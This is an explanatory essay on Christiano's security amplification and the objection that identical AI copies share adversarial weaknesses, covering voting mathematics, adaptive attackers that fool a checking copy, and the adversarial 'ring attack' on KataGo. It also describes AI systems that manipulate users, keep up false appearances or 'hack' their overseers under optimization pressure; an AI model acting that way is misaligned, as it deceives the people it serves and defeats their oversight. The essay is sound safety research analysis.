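# Why identical copies of an AI share adversarial weaknesses: the independence objection to security amplification

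## Two ways a well-behaved AI can fail, and two proposed repairs

Security amplification is a proposal in AI safety research for making AI systems harder to attack. It combines several copies of one system into a group, in the hope that an input that would make a single copy misbehave will not make the group misbehave. The researcher Paul Christiano proposed it in October 2016 as part of a larger plan for training AI systems on tasks too difficult for people to check. Whether it can work depends largely on how likely the other copies are to fail on an input that makes one copy fail.

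Here, a copy is one running instance of a model. All copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. In the thought experiments, the copies are often copies of a person, with the same mind. A group is the whole system built from copies, including the rule that combines their answers into one.

### One round of iterated amplification

The larger plan, called iterated amplification, is meant for tasks too complex for a person to supervise directly. A machine-learning system needs some signal of how well it is doing, and for many tasks a person can provide one by demonstrating good answers or judging the system's attempts. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that nobody can do this for a task like planning a city's transit network. One person cannot take in everything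 relevant to the choice, and waiting to see how the finished network performs would delay each lesson by ten years.

Suppose the question is which of two transit designs is better. A human overseer breaks it into smaller questions: how useful each design is, what each would cost in total, and what could go wrong. A separate copy of the current model answers each one. The overseer then uses the answers to choose a design, which also requires value judgments, such as how much money a shorter wait is worth. The overseer and the copies together form the group, which is slower than a single copy but should give a better answer.

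After the group has answered many such questions, a fast model trains on the questions and answers until it can produce the slow group's kind of answer directly, with no overseer and no subquestions. This step is called distillation. The next round begins with copies of the improved model. A single copy can now answer a question about total cost, which an earlier model could handle only in pieces such as construction and maintenance, so the overseer can move on to harder questions. In the first round, the model answers at random and the overseer does all the work. If everything goes well, the last model approximates what an exponentially large team of copies of the overseer would have done.

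The plan assumes that people can do two things, which OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates with the example of defending a computer network. They must be able to break a task into clear smaller parts, here considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. They must also be able to do very small instances of the task unaided, such as telling whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

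The evidence for the plan is thin. Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. Their model learned the tasks almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. But they said clearly that the experiments gave no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) still lists the idea among the proposed ways of using AI to extend human oversight.

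Those experiments used only imitation for the distillation step. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an explainer that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes his full plan, in which imitation mainly gives the new model a starting point. Reinforcement learning, with rewards the group helps to set, is the main way to keep the model well behaved, and further training is meant to make it robust to unusual inputs.

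### Bad luck and bad inputs

All of this is of little use unless the group stays well behaved as it grows stronger. Christiano wanted to preserve corrigibility. A corrigible agent cooperates with the people in charge. It is honest, open to correction and willing to follow instructions. Some writers use the word more narrowly, for an AI that doesn't resist being switched off. Christiano's *Corrigibility* (2017) uses it in the broadest sense, for an AI that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix their mistakes and remain in control of their resources.

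Christiano first framed his proposals around "benign" agents, which act in accordance with their overseers' preferences, but in 2017 he wrote that he should have been arguing for corrigibility all along. He reasoned that a roughly corrigible agent will want its remaining defects fixed, so small errors shrink over time. Failure can then be treated as a discrete event that a copy either does or does not commit, which makes it possible to talk about failure probabilities. Christiano readily acknowledged that this is an intuition he has not proved, and according to the FAQ, he would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if it turned out to be wrong.

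Christiano distinguished two kinds of failure by imagining many copies of himself working together on a problem. On one day in a million, a copy might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The urge is unrelated to what the copy is reading, and there is no reason for another copy to feel it on the same day.

Suppose someone shows a copy a clever argument for sabotaging the joint work, and it persuades him. It does so because of what it contains and how Paul thinks. Every copy thinks like Paul, so if ten copies saw the argument, all ten would become saboteurs. An input like this is a *bad input*, one on which a copy fails with unacceptably high probability. An *attack* is a bad input that a person or search process has found and uses.

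Current language models fail in both ways. Because a model's output is partly random, it sometimes gets a step wrong that it usually gets right, and these errors add up over a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) addresses this by sampling one model repeatedly at each step and accepting an answer only when it leads by a set number of votes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The method relies on the samples being independent and on the right answer being the most likely one.

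A bad input breaks both conditions. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that a single adversarial prompt can make all the agents in a system fail at once. It worries most that a human operator would see several agents that have checked the work and confidently agree.

**Reliability amplification** is Christiano's name for the problem of making chance failures rarer. The problem is pressing for iterated amplification, which makes such failures more common when done naively. If each copy fails 1% of the time, and any one of ten copies can ruin the group's answer, the group fails almost 10% of the time. If that group is then distilled faithfully and ten copies of the result form a second group, the second group fails about 63% of the time.

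His task, roughly, starts with an agent that is ε-close to a benign one, for some small ε. Such an agent can be pictured as a lottery that yields a well-behaved agent with probability 1 − ε and a hostile one with probability ε. The goal is to combine several draws into a group of similar ability that is δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε. In his sketch of a solution, three agents discuss what to do, each propose an action, and vote, because he expects two hostile draws out of three to be very rare.

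The benign agent in the definition has to be benign on *every* input. An agent that behaves well on almost every input but always gives in to one particular argument is not ε-close to benign for any small ε. So reliability amplification does not try to handle such arguments, which Christiano treated as a separate problem.

**Security amplification** is the problem of combining copies of an AI so that bad inputs become harder to find. Given an agent that responds in a second, for example, the task is to run it many times, over perhaps a day, to implement a significantly more secure agent. "Significantly" means that each round should multiply the attacker's work rather than add a fixed amount to it. If each round doubles the work, ten rounds multiply it by about a thousand.

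The starting agent must already be fairly secure. Christiano thought an agent that often fails on random inputs was probably a hopeless case. He judged humans secure enough, since other humans cannot reliably exploit them. His candidate method was meta-execution, in which many copies of the agent work on a question and each sees only a small piece of it.

### Why difficulty is the measure

Security depends on how easily someone can find a bad input, so it can't be defined by the simpler measure of what share of all inputs are bad. In one of Christiano's thought experiments, an agent fails whenever it sees the phrase "not playing solitaire". Fewer than one in 10²⁷ of the possible strings of a thousand letters and spaces contain that phrase, so the agent is almost perfectly safe by the simpler measure. But anyone who knows the phrase can type it in a few seconds.

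The share of bad inputs measures how often an agent would fail on random inputs, but attackers do not choose inputs at random. The difficulty of finding a bad input is what matters in practice, because nobody will come across one if the search takes exponentially long. Christiano also described the goal as acceptable behavior, with high probability, on inputs from any source that is sufficiently easy to sample from. A program that prints attacks using little compute is such a source, so an agent it defeats is insecure, however rare the attacks are among all possible strings.

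This measure is vague because difficulty depends on how the attacker searches. An input that a person would never find may be easy to find for a program with access to the model's weights. Christiano acknowledged this and asked only that *some* notion of difficulty rise significantly with each round. That seems too lenient a standard for security, because attackers can choose how to search, and making one method a thousand times harder does little good if another stays easy.

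### What the repair was for, and what it leaves alone

Security amplification had two purposes, both stemming from the weaknesses of human judgment. People respond badly to trickery and threats, and a flaw in the interface they use to give their judgments can do as much damage. A model that learns to imitate a person, or to win a person's approval, inherits these weaknesses along with the person's good sense. Christiano proposed to gradually remove them by training a model on the human, combining copies of it into a more secure group, training a new model on the group, and repeating the process. Fewer of the human's weaknesses would survive each round, and the models would not need to become more capable.

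The second purpose concerns search. Suppose a program generates a million candidate plans and keeps the one that an overseer rates highest. Some plans score well because they are good, and others because they happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgment. The harder the program searches, the more likely it is to pick a plan of the second kind. Selecting for high ratings is enough to turn up bad inputs for the overseer even if nobody intends harm, so the definition of an attack has to include search processes as well as people. Christiano and colleagues describe how a system that optimizes hard for a measure like users' reported satisfaction might keep up false appearances or manipulate the users. If bad inputs for the overseer were hard enough to find, developers could search aggressively for outputs that it rates highly and still trust the result. In 2016 Christiano thought this was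 one of the most plausible ways to get the benefits of large-scale search safely.

He also said that even complete success would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human. Weaknesses introduced by the learning process would remain, as would any that follow from limits on what a given kind of model can represent or learn. The most he hoped for was a system as secure as the learning algorithm that produced it, and he said that developers would have to deal with the remaining weaknesses separately. Security amplification also cannot protect an overseer from the model it is training, because each distillation step already requires an overseer who can tell what the new model is doing.

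This concession is larger than it may look, because every round ends in distillation. Each time, the learning process may introduce a weakness that no human ever had, and every copy in the next group will then have it.

The independence objection is that copies of one model share its weaknesses, so an input that breaks one copy will tend to break them all, however many there are. An attacker who knows how the group works will search for an input that defeats the whole group, including the rule that combines the copies' answers.

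## Why a vote among copies fails on a shared bad input

The simplest way to combine copies of an AI is to give them all the same input and take the majority answer. Engineers have long used such votes to protect hardware. If three components fail independently, two will rarely fail at the same time, so the majority is usually right. A short calculation shows when voting also works for copies of an AI and when it makes errors more likely.

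### Three copies and one input

The failure rate θ(x) of an input x is the probability that one copy fails on it. This is a probability because a copy can behave randomly, as language models do.

Suppose the copies make their random choices separately. They are then conditionally independent, meaning that for a given input, one copy's failure doesn't change the probability that another fails. Suppose also that the votes are counted correctly and that the group fails when at least two of its three copies fail. These assumptions favor the group.

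Exactly two copies fail with probability 3θ²(1 − θ), because any one of the three could be the copy that gets it right. All three fail with probability θ³. Adding these together gives the failure rate of the group:

P(group fails on x) = 3θ² − 2θ³

If one copy fails 1% of the time, the group fails about 0.03% of the time, so voting makes failure more than thirty times rarer. But if one copy fails 60% of the time, the group fails 64.8% of the time. A larger group would fail even less often in the first case and even more often in the second.

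| One copy fails | Majority of three fails | Majority of eleven fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% | less than one time in a billion |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.97% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Subtracting a single copy's failure rate, θ, from the group's leaves θ(1 − θ)(2θ − 1), which is negative when θ is between 0 and one half and positive when it is between one half and 1. A majority vote therefore fails less often than a single copy on inputs the copies usually get right, and more often on inputs they usually get wrong.

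A deterministic copy always gives the same response to the same input, so its failure rate on any input is either 0 or 1. The formula leaves both values unchanged. Asking three such copies takes three times as much compute as asking one and never changes the answer.

Iterated amplification would repeat the vote in every round. If each newly distilled model reproduces the group's failure rates exactly, an input that defeats the first model 60% of the time defeats the first group about 65% of the time, the second 72%, the third 80% and the fourth 90%. An input that defeats the first model 40% of the time defeats the fourth group about 10% of the time.

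The inputs that beat the group more than half the time are the same ones that beat a single copy more than half the time, no matter how many copies vote or how many rounds there are. Christiano wanted each round to multiply the attacker's work, but an attacker looking for such an input still has exactly the same search to do.

Voting helps against weaker attacks. For some uses, an input is bad if it makes a single copy fail even 5% of the time. A three-way vote brings the group's failure rate under that limit for any input on which a single copy fails less than about 13.5% of the time. With enough copies, a vote can do the same for any input on which a single copy fails less than half the time, but it does not help against the strongest attacks, which make each copy fail at least that often.

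### How often copies fail together

Reliability figures usually average over many inputs, which can make a vote look much safer than it is. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were studying a proposal to make software safer for uses such as flight control by having several teams each write a program to the same specification, running all the programs, and taking a vote. In their model, θ(x) is the share of all the programs that programmers might write that would fail on input x. The same mathematics applies to copies of an AI if θ(x) is the share of runs that fail on x.

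On a fixed input, two copies both fail with probability θ(x)². To find how often they fail together in ordinary use, average this over the inputs that users send, which gives E[θ²]. Let p be the average failure rate of one copy. The variance of θ, which measures how much the failure rate differs between inputs, is by definition E[θ²] − p². Rearranging gives:

P(both copies fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The first term, p², is the probability that two copies both fail if their failures are independent. The variance, which is never negative, is the amount by which the true probability exceeds p².

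Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two coins. Under one set of conditions each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.26, the average of 0.16 and 0.36. Neither coin affects the other, but they agree slightly more often than independent coins would because they share the same conditions, just as copies share an input.

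They also proved that copies fail independently across inputs only if θ is the same on every input that has a chance of coming up, so a low average failure rate is not enough to make failures independent. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that if one program fails on a randomly chosen input, that input is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand times will therefore generally fail together more than once in a million, and experiments with independently written software have confirmed this.

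Even small differences in difficulty between inputs can make voting much less reliable. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. The average failure rate is about 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion times. In the example, it takes seventeen programs to do that well.

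That figure is an average over ordinary use. If someone fed the seventeen programs only the hardest inputs, where each program has a 10% chance of failing, the majority would fail about once in 90,000 inputs. This is still a good result, because even on the hardest inputs in this example, each program's chance of failing is far below one half.

### Two systems with the same failure rate

Two AI systems can each fail on 1% of randomly chosen inputs for different reasons. System A has a 1% chance of failing on every input, so all its failures are bad luck. System B always fails on one particular 1% of inputs and never on the rest, so all its failures come from bad inputs.

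| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy, random inputs | 1% | 1% |
| Three-way vote, random inputs | 0.03% | 1% |
| Three-way vote, input chosen by an attacker | 0.03% | 100% |

For System A, the variance is zero, so two copies fail together once in 10,000 times, as independence predicts. For System B, the variance is 0.0099. Adding p², which is 0.0001, gives 0.01, so two copies fail together as often as one copy fails alone. Voting therefore does not reduce System B's failure rate, even when nobody is attacking it.

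The gap between the two systems widens when an attacker chooses the input. The attacker gains nothing by choosing against System A, because all its inputs are equally safe. Against System B, the attacker needs to find only one bad input, which takes about a hundred random guesses on average, and can then reuse it every time. If bad inputs were rarer, finding one would take longer, but the vote would still add nothing to the search time.

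A developer who knows only that a system fails 1% of the time can't tell which kind it is. One way to find out is to rerun the inputs on which it failed. System A would fail again on about 1% of them, and System B would fail on all of them. Real systems will usually have some failures that seldom recur and some that recur almost every time.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that as the number of voters in such a mixed system grows without limit, the group's failure rate on random inputs approaches the share of inputs on which θ is above one half, plus half the share on which it is exactly one half. In one of their examples this limit is 5 in a million, and adding programs cannot bring the failure rate below it. In another, the best number of programs is seven, and adding more makes the system worse because the harm on the hard inputs outweighs the benefit on the easy ones.

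They also considered a system that works perfectly except on a small set of inputs, where 60% of programs fail. In that case a vote is worse than a single program, even though the average failure rate is tiny. They thought this case was perhaps highly unlikely. That may be fair for software whose inputs come from ordinary use, as their model assumes, but an attacker searches for exactly these inputs.

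Even when copies fail independently, a majority vote helps only if each copy is more likely than not to get the input right. Suppose an attacker sends the same input over and over, and each copy fails on it 90% of the time. Because there is only one input, the failure rate doesn't vary, so the copies' failures are statistically independent. A majority vote among three copies still fails 97.2% of the time.

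### What the reliability scheme assumes

Christiano's scheme for reliability amplification also uses three agents and a vote, and the best result he hoped for has the same mathematical form. If each agent is independently hostile with probability ε, at least two of the three are hostile with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or roughly 3ε² when ε is small.

But unlike θ(x), ε does not depend on the input. A benign agent must be benign on every input, so no input, however cleverly chosen, can make a draw from Christiano's lottery fail with a probability above ε. System A fits this description if one draw in a hundred is hostile whatever the input. System B never fits, because none of its copies is benign.

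Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, noticed this restriction when the proposal reappeared on an online forum for the field in early 2019. Shah commented that the scheme seemed to need agents with a small probability of failure on any given input, and that it would make things worse on a question an agent was very likely to get wrong. Partway through the comment, Shah realised that Christiano had set this case aside as the separate problem of security amplification.

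Another reader asked whether the method relied on independent results, and said that combining three identical agents would not help. Christiano answered "Yes" and pointed to the requirement that a benign agent be benign on all inputs. So Christiano and his readers agreed that voting fails on shared bad inputs.

Shah also asked where a failure that doesn't depend on the input would come from. Shah expected an agent to fail in response to something in particular, so if the agents received only inputs too small to cause trouble, it was not clear why they would have any probability of failing.

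The hostility may come from training. Perhaps one training run in a hundred produces a hostile model. Three copies of a trained model all come from the same run, so if one is hostile, all are, and a vote among them gives no protection. The scheme would need three separately trained models. The hostility may also come from randomness in each run of a single model, like the sudden urge in Christiano's thought experiment. In that case, separate runs of the same model are independent, and voting can help.

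Even when failures are purely random, the formula describes something close to the best case. Christiano gave the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks among the hundred at random. Three agents will usually give three different answers. If the agents with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, nothing distinguishes the bad one, so no voting rule can get the failure rate below 1%. Christiano therefore had his three agents talk before they vote, hoping that benign agents would be at least somewhat better than chance at recognising good proposals.

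### How much the objection proves

Christiano stated the objection himself. In his example, a clever argument turns all ten copies of him into saboteurs. The argument works on him consistently, so his failure rate on it is close to 1.

The conclusion also holds for arguments that don't always succeed. Suppose an argument persuades each copy 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will then persuade at least six of the ten copies 99.8% of the time. If it persuades each copy only 10% of the time, it will persuade at least six only about once in 7,000 attempts. If Christiano knew only that the argument had once persuaded a copy of him, he would not know which of these cases he was in.

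The claim that "an input that breaks one copy breaks them all" is true only of deterministic copies that receive the same input. If copies behave randomly, a single failure may just be bad luck. But if one copy would fail on an input more than half the time, though not always, a majority vote among conditionally independent copies is even more likely to fail on it. This follows from arithmetic alone, without assumptions about how minds or neural networks work. It does not show that such inputs exist for a given AI, or that anyone can find them.

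The one-half threshold applies only to majority voting. Littlewood and Rushby use the example of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which has two protection systems. Either can shut down the reactor, so it stays running in an emergency only if both miss the danger. A group of three copies could work similarly if any copy could veto a harmful action. An attack that independently fools each copy 90% of the time would then succeed 72.9% of the time, compared with 90% for one copy and 97.2% for a majority vote.

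Giving each copy a veto would make the group block more harmless actions. Littlewood and Rushby note a similar problem with systems in which either part can act alone, which may act more often when they shouldn't. An attacker who only wants to stop the group from working would need to fool just one copy. A veto also doesn't help when the failure rate is 100%, because no copy ever objects.

The calculation also assumes that every copy sees the same input. Christiano's proposal for security amplification drops this assumption by giving each copy only a small piece of the input. This only had to prevent attacks that succeed with significant probability, and he hoped that reliability amplification could then deal with the remaining chance failures.

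The arithmetic supports this division of labour. If a method lowered the failure rate on an attacker's best input from 90% to 30%, a single copy would still be far too dangerous to trust. But a majority vote of three copies would fail 21.6% of the time, a vote of eleven would fail about 8% of the time, and adding more copies would lower the rate further. If the method lowered the rate only to 60%, adding copies would raise it again.

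## Attackers who optimize against the whole group

A group of copies takes an input and returns an answer, just as a single copy does. An attacker can therefore treat the group as one larger system and look for inputs that make it fail. Security researchers call attackers adaptive if they know how a defence works and optimize against all of it at once.

Suppose one copy answers questions and a second copy checks each answer for signs of manipulation. An attack designed for the first copy alone may produce an answer so odd that the second copy rejects it. An adaptive attacker tests inputs on both copies and keeps changing them until the first copy writes an answer that the second accepts. The check helps only if inputs that get past both copies are harder to find than inputs that get past one.

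### What an attack costs

Let θ_G(x) be the group's failure rate on input x, and let τ be the highest failure rate that its users can accept. One way to define the group's security is then:

security of G = the expected cost of finding an x with θ_G(x) > τ, by the cheapest method open to the attacker

Effort might be measured in money, computing time or the number of inputs tried. Counting only the method that takes the least effort makes this standard stricter than Christiano's, which asked that some notion of difficulty rise. It also makes security hard to measure. The effort an experimenter spends to find a bad input is an approximate upper limit on the group's security, but a failed attack sets no lower limit because somebody may later find an easier method.

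The number of copies is a poor guide to how many tries an attacker needs, because that also depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose a group fails only if all five of its copies fail. Each copy reads a different part of the input, and a random text has a one in 100 chance of making a copy fail. An attacker who submits random inputs and learns only whether the whole group failed will need about ten billion tries. If the attacker can see which copies failed, they can keep the parts that worked and replace the rest. Working on one part at a time takes about 100 tries per copy, or 500 in all.

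The fifth copy multiplies the work by 100 for an attacker who sees only the final result, but adds just 100 tries for one who can watch the copies. Christiano needed each round of amplification to multiply the work, so his approach depends heavily on what the attacker can see. Anyone who has the model's weights can run the copies privately and watch them all.

The attacker may be an outsider, such as a criminal who sends the group inputs or plants text where the group will read it. The search can also happen during training. If developers reward a new model whenever the group approves of its work, training will reinforce whatever earns approval, including outputs that exploit a flaw in the group's judgment. The model also gets feedback on every one of perhaps millions of attempts, which few outsiders can arrange.

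A group can even create the problem for itself, if it generates many plans and keeps the one that its members rate highest.

### Dai's two routes to security

In 2016 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked Christiano whether a system could withstand this kind of search. Dai hoped that controlling AI would not require robustness to adversarial inputs at all. Christiano replied that it depended on the adversary. A powerful enough attacker can always break a system's physical security, and he found it easy to believe that a computational attacker smarter than the defender could always do something similar. He would be happy with safety against attackers no smarter than the best AI that anyone could build with the available computing power. He said ordinary security flaws are a problem because an attacker doesn't need to be much smarter than the defender to exploit them.

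Dai agreed that limiting the attacker sounded as if it should make the problem easier, but could not see how. Dai knew two ways to make a computer system secure. The defenders can prove that it is secure, but the proof requires a precise formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI". Or they can find and fix the flaws before the attacker finds them, which is hopeless if the attacker is even slightly smarter than they are.

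Christiano thought adversarial training was the only viable candidate. In his version, a red team looks for inputs that cause catastrophic failures, and the system trains on them. Dai objected that a red team finds only the flaws its abilities let it find. Another AI that costs no more to build might have different abilities and find different flaws, so an attacker can get through even if it is "no smarter" overall. Dai also pointed out that a human judge would have to teach the red team what counts as a catastrophic failure, so the red team would miss any failure the judge could not recognise.

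Christiano said he did not have a solution "or anything close", only an approach that seemed plausible. He hoped to gradually make bad inputs harder to find, and he soon published the idea as security amplification. It differs from both of Dai's routes because it offers no proof and was meant to fix flaws without anyone discovering what they are. Christiano wanted to avoid relying on discovery partly because the attackers may be smarter than the defenders. The group would instead handle all its inputs in a way that gives flaws less chance to do damage.

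This answers Dai's point about smarter attackers if such a way of handling inputs exists. Dai's doubt about the limit on the attacker remains, because Christiano acknowledged that his proposal didn't use that limit.

The limit still affects whether the result is good enough. Iterated amplification aims to produce more capable models, and Christiano's standard allows the attacker to use AI that is just as capable. Suppose each round doubles the work needed for a successful attack, but better AI lets attackers do three times as much work for the same money. After ten rounds, an attack takes about 1,000 times as much work, but attackers can afford about 59,000 times as much, so the group has become easier to break even though every round of security amplification succeeded.

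### Yudkowsky and Czynski on pressure from inside

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2018 that the group might build its own attacker. He doubted that a very large group of people with IQs of 90, each working for a single day, could ever do advanced technical work. For example, he could not see how people who started the day knowing only arithmetic, and had learned some algebra by the end of it, would collectively invent Hessian-free optimization, a mathematical technique for training neural networks.

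They might manage it by running a process smarter than any of them. For example, the group could carry out a program that generates candidate designs and keeps the ones the members approve of. But that amounts to training something much smarter than the members to get high ratings from them. Yudkowsky expected that it would, by default, "hack" them, because people are not secure systems.

Christiano agreed with much of this. He wrote that well-meaning members can carry out a search that works against them, which leaves the original problem unsolved. Amplification works only if a group can become more capable without that kind of search. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how far people can break intellectual work into smaller pieces, and he hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks. His published experiments did not settle it, because a hand-written program broke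 up the tasks.

As a further safeguard for the models that the group trains, Christiano wanted the overseer to be smarter than the model in training and to have some insight into its reasoning, perhaps because the two share weights. Yudkowsky's example reverses this, with something clever learning to please less clever people. Christiano said that ensuring the overseer always stays ahead is itself a hard problem.

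Christiano planned to avoid hostile search inside the group and to make the group withstand hostile inputs from outside. An online critic who writes as Czynski later attacked the first part of this plan, arguing that there is always pressure towards misalignment, even in the ordinary case where one person acts on another's behalf. Czynski saw the scheme's core problem as its assumption that someone can engineer a non-adversarial environment, when any real solution must survive an adversarial one.

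Christiano replied that removing the pressure was his goal and that he had never claimed to have achieved it. He thought human agents were a poor comparison, because evolution has given people interests of their own. He also listed three pressures that worried him. Members may deliberately run searches to stay competitive and be unable to align those searches. Ideas may spread among members because they are good at spreading. A member may start to pursue harmful goals, either at random or in response to certain inputs. He cited security amplification as part of his work on the last two problems, but allowed that a critic could defensibly say his writings gave no real reason for optimism. Czynski called the answers handwaving that had not changed in years.

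The charge is wrong about security amplification, whose purpose is to withstand hostile inputs. It is stronger as a criticism of the larger plan. Christiano's answer to Yudkowsky requires that there be no hostile search inside the group, and he had a goal and some research directions for this, but no method he could show to work.

### Why a group might avoid attacking itself

One might expect less hostility inside a group than outside it because the group writes most of its own questions. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an analysis by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, develops this point. It covers plans in which a helper model helps train or check a main model. For each plan, FAR.AI gave subjective ratings of the main model's ability and incentive to exploit the helper's weaknesses.

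| Plan | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| AI systems that help people judge another AI's work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated amplification by imitation | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools for auditing a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

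In iterated amplification by imitation, each new model learns only to copy the group's answers. A copy that writes subquestions for other copies is highly capable of exploiting them, because it may have a good deal of information about the weaknesses they share. But it needs useful answers, so it has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the other copies fail. Training for approval creates the opposite incentive, because a model can gain from any output that fools the judge.

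This is a good argument, but only about subquestions. An outsider may write the original question or the documents the group consults, and has a strong incentive to make them dangerous. The copies also have to know which questions to avoid. If a clever argument for sabotage would persuade every copy, none may recognise the danger in time. The low rating also applies only to the version that relies on imitation. Christiano's full plan relies mainly on reinforcement learning, and FAR.AI rated the incentive to exploit as high in plans of that type.

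FAR.AI also warned that one adversarial subquestion could "infect" the rest of the question tree, because other copies build on the answer. This can start without an attacker, since chance failures add up across many copies. The harm then spreads unless the copies that read the bad answer reject it.

### A test in the game of Go

FAR.AI's best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit any machine-learning system doing non-trivial work at the time. Some of its strongest evidence came from its own research on Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones.

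KataGo, which the programmer David Wu introduced in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when the researchers attacked it. Its neural network takes a board position and mainly estimates which next moves are most plausible and how likely each player is to win. A search procedure plays out the promising moves, runs the network on the resulting positions, and uses the results to choose what to examine next. Programmers call each step of this search a visit, so more visits mean more runs of the same network.

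KataGo's network plays better with search than without it, as David Wu explains in a March 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. KataGo plays many games against itself using search, the network learns to predict this stronger play, and the cycle repeats.

Christiano has treated AlphaGo, an earlier program that also combines a network with search, as a model of amplification. The search corresponds to the slow group because it calls one network many times, and training the network to predict the search's result corresponds to distillation. KataGo is therefore a rough test of whether this cycle makes a system secure as well as strong.

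In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed version of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. While planning its moves, the adversary ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it learned to win.

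Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The researchers then added a rule against passing too early, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the repaired program. They trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it exploited a flaw that was much harder to fix.

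The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary loses even to amateurs. Training it took a little under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Games the adversary won |
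|---|---|
| None | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as much search, KataGo still lost nearly three games in four. A single move at that setting takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers concluded that search improves robustness but is not a practical defence against this attack.

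This is probably because the search uses the network both to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the resulting positions. If the network misevaluates rings of stones, it will tend to do so throughout the search, until the search goes deep enough to reach the capture itself.

Go players had used KataGo for years before this, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited the flaw. One of the researchers, an expert player, then learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. Years of public use had not revealed a flaw that people could easily exploit once they knew about it, so that record was weak evidence of KataGo's security.

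### Attempts to repair the Go programs

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring attack in progress. Within months the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring attack. But each gain in its win rate took more compute than before, so they thought that training KataGo much more on such positions might eventually make exploiting it require an impractical amount of compute.

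Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the limits of such defences. They first attacked newer KataGo networks, which had trained on many more ring positions. Another ring attack beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Its win rate was 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the work. A different adversary exploited an unrelated blind spot, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and won 91% of games at 512 visits. Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained another ring adversary, which beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

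They also ran an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. With enough search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the earlier adversaries. The last adversary still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter as much compute. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits with less than 5% of the compute.

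Wu had suggested that the flaw might come from KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board locally and may not generalise to large groups of stones. So the researchers built a professional-level Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. After some further training against the new program, a ring adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers came to suspect the training method these programs share, in which a program plays only against itself.

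The arms race also gives a rough measure of whether search multiplies an attacker's work. When the researchers quadrupled KataGo's search from 256 to 1,024 visits, the adversary new to the arms race needed slightly more than four times as much compute, largely because practice games against a slower KataGo took more compute. The attacker uses that extra compute once, in training, while the defender has to run the extra search on every move of every game. At 4,096 visits this adversary stalled at a 4% win rate, so more search defeated one attack, but it did not defeat the last adversary from the arms race.

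Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little compute. In the arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. That should encourage defenders, but the attacker can study the finished defence and train again.

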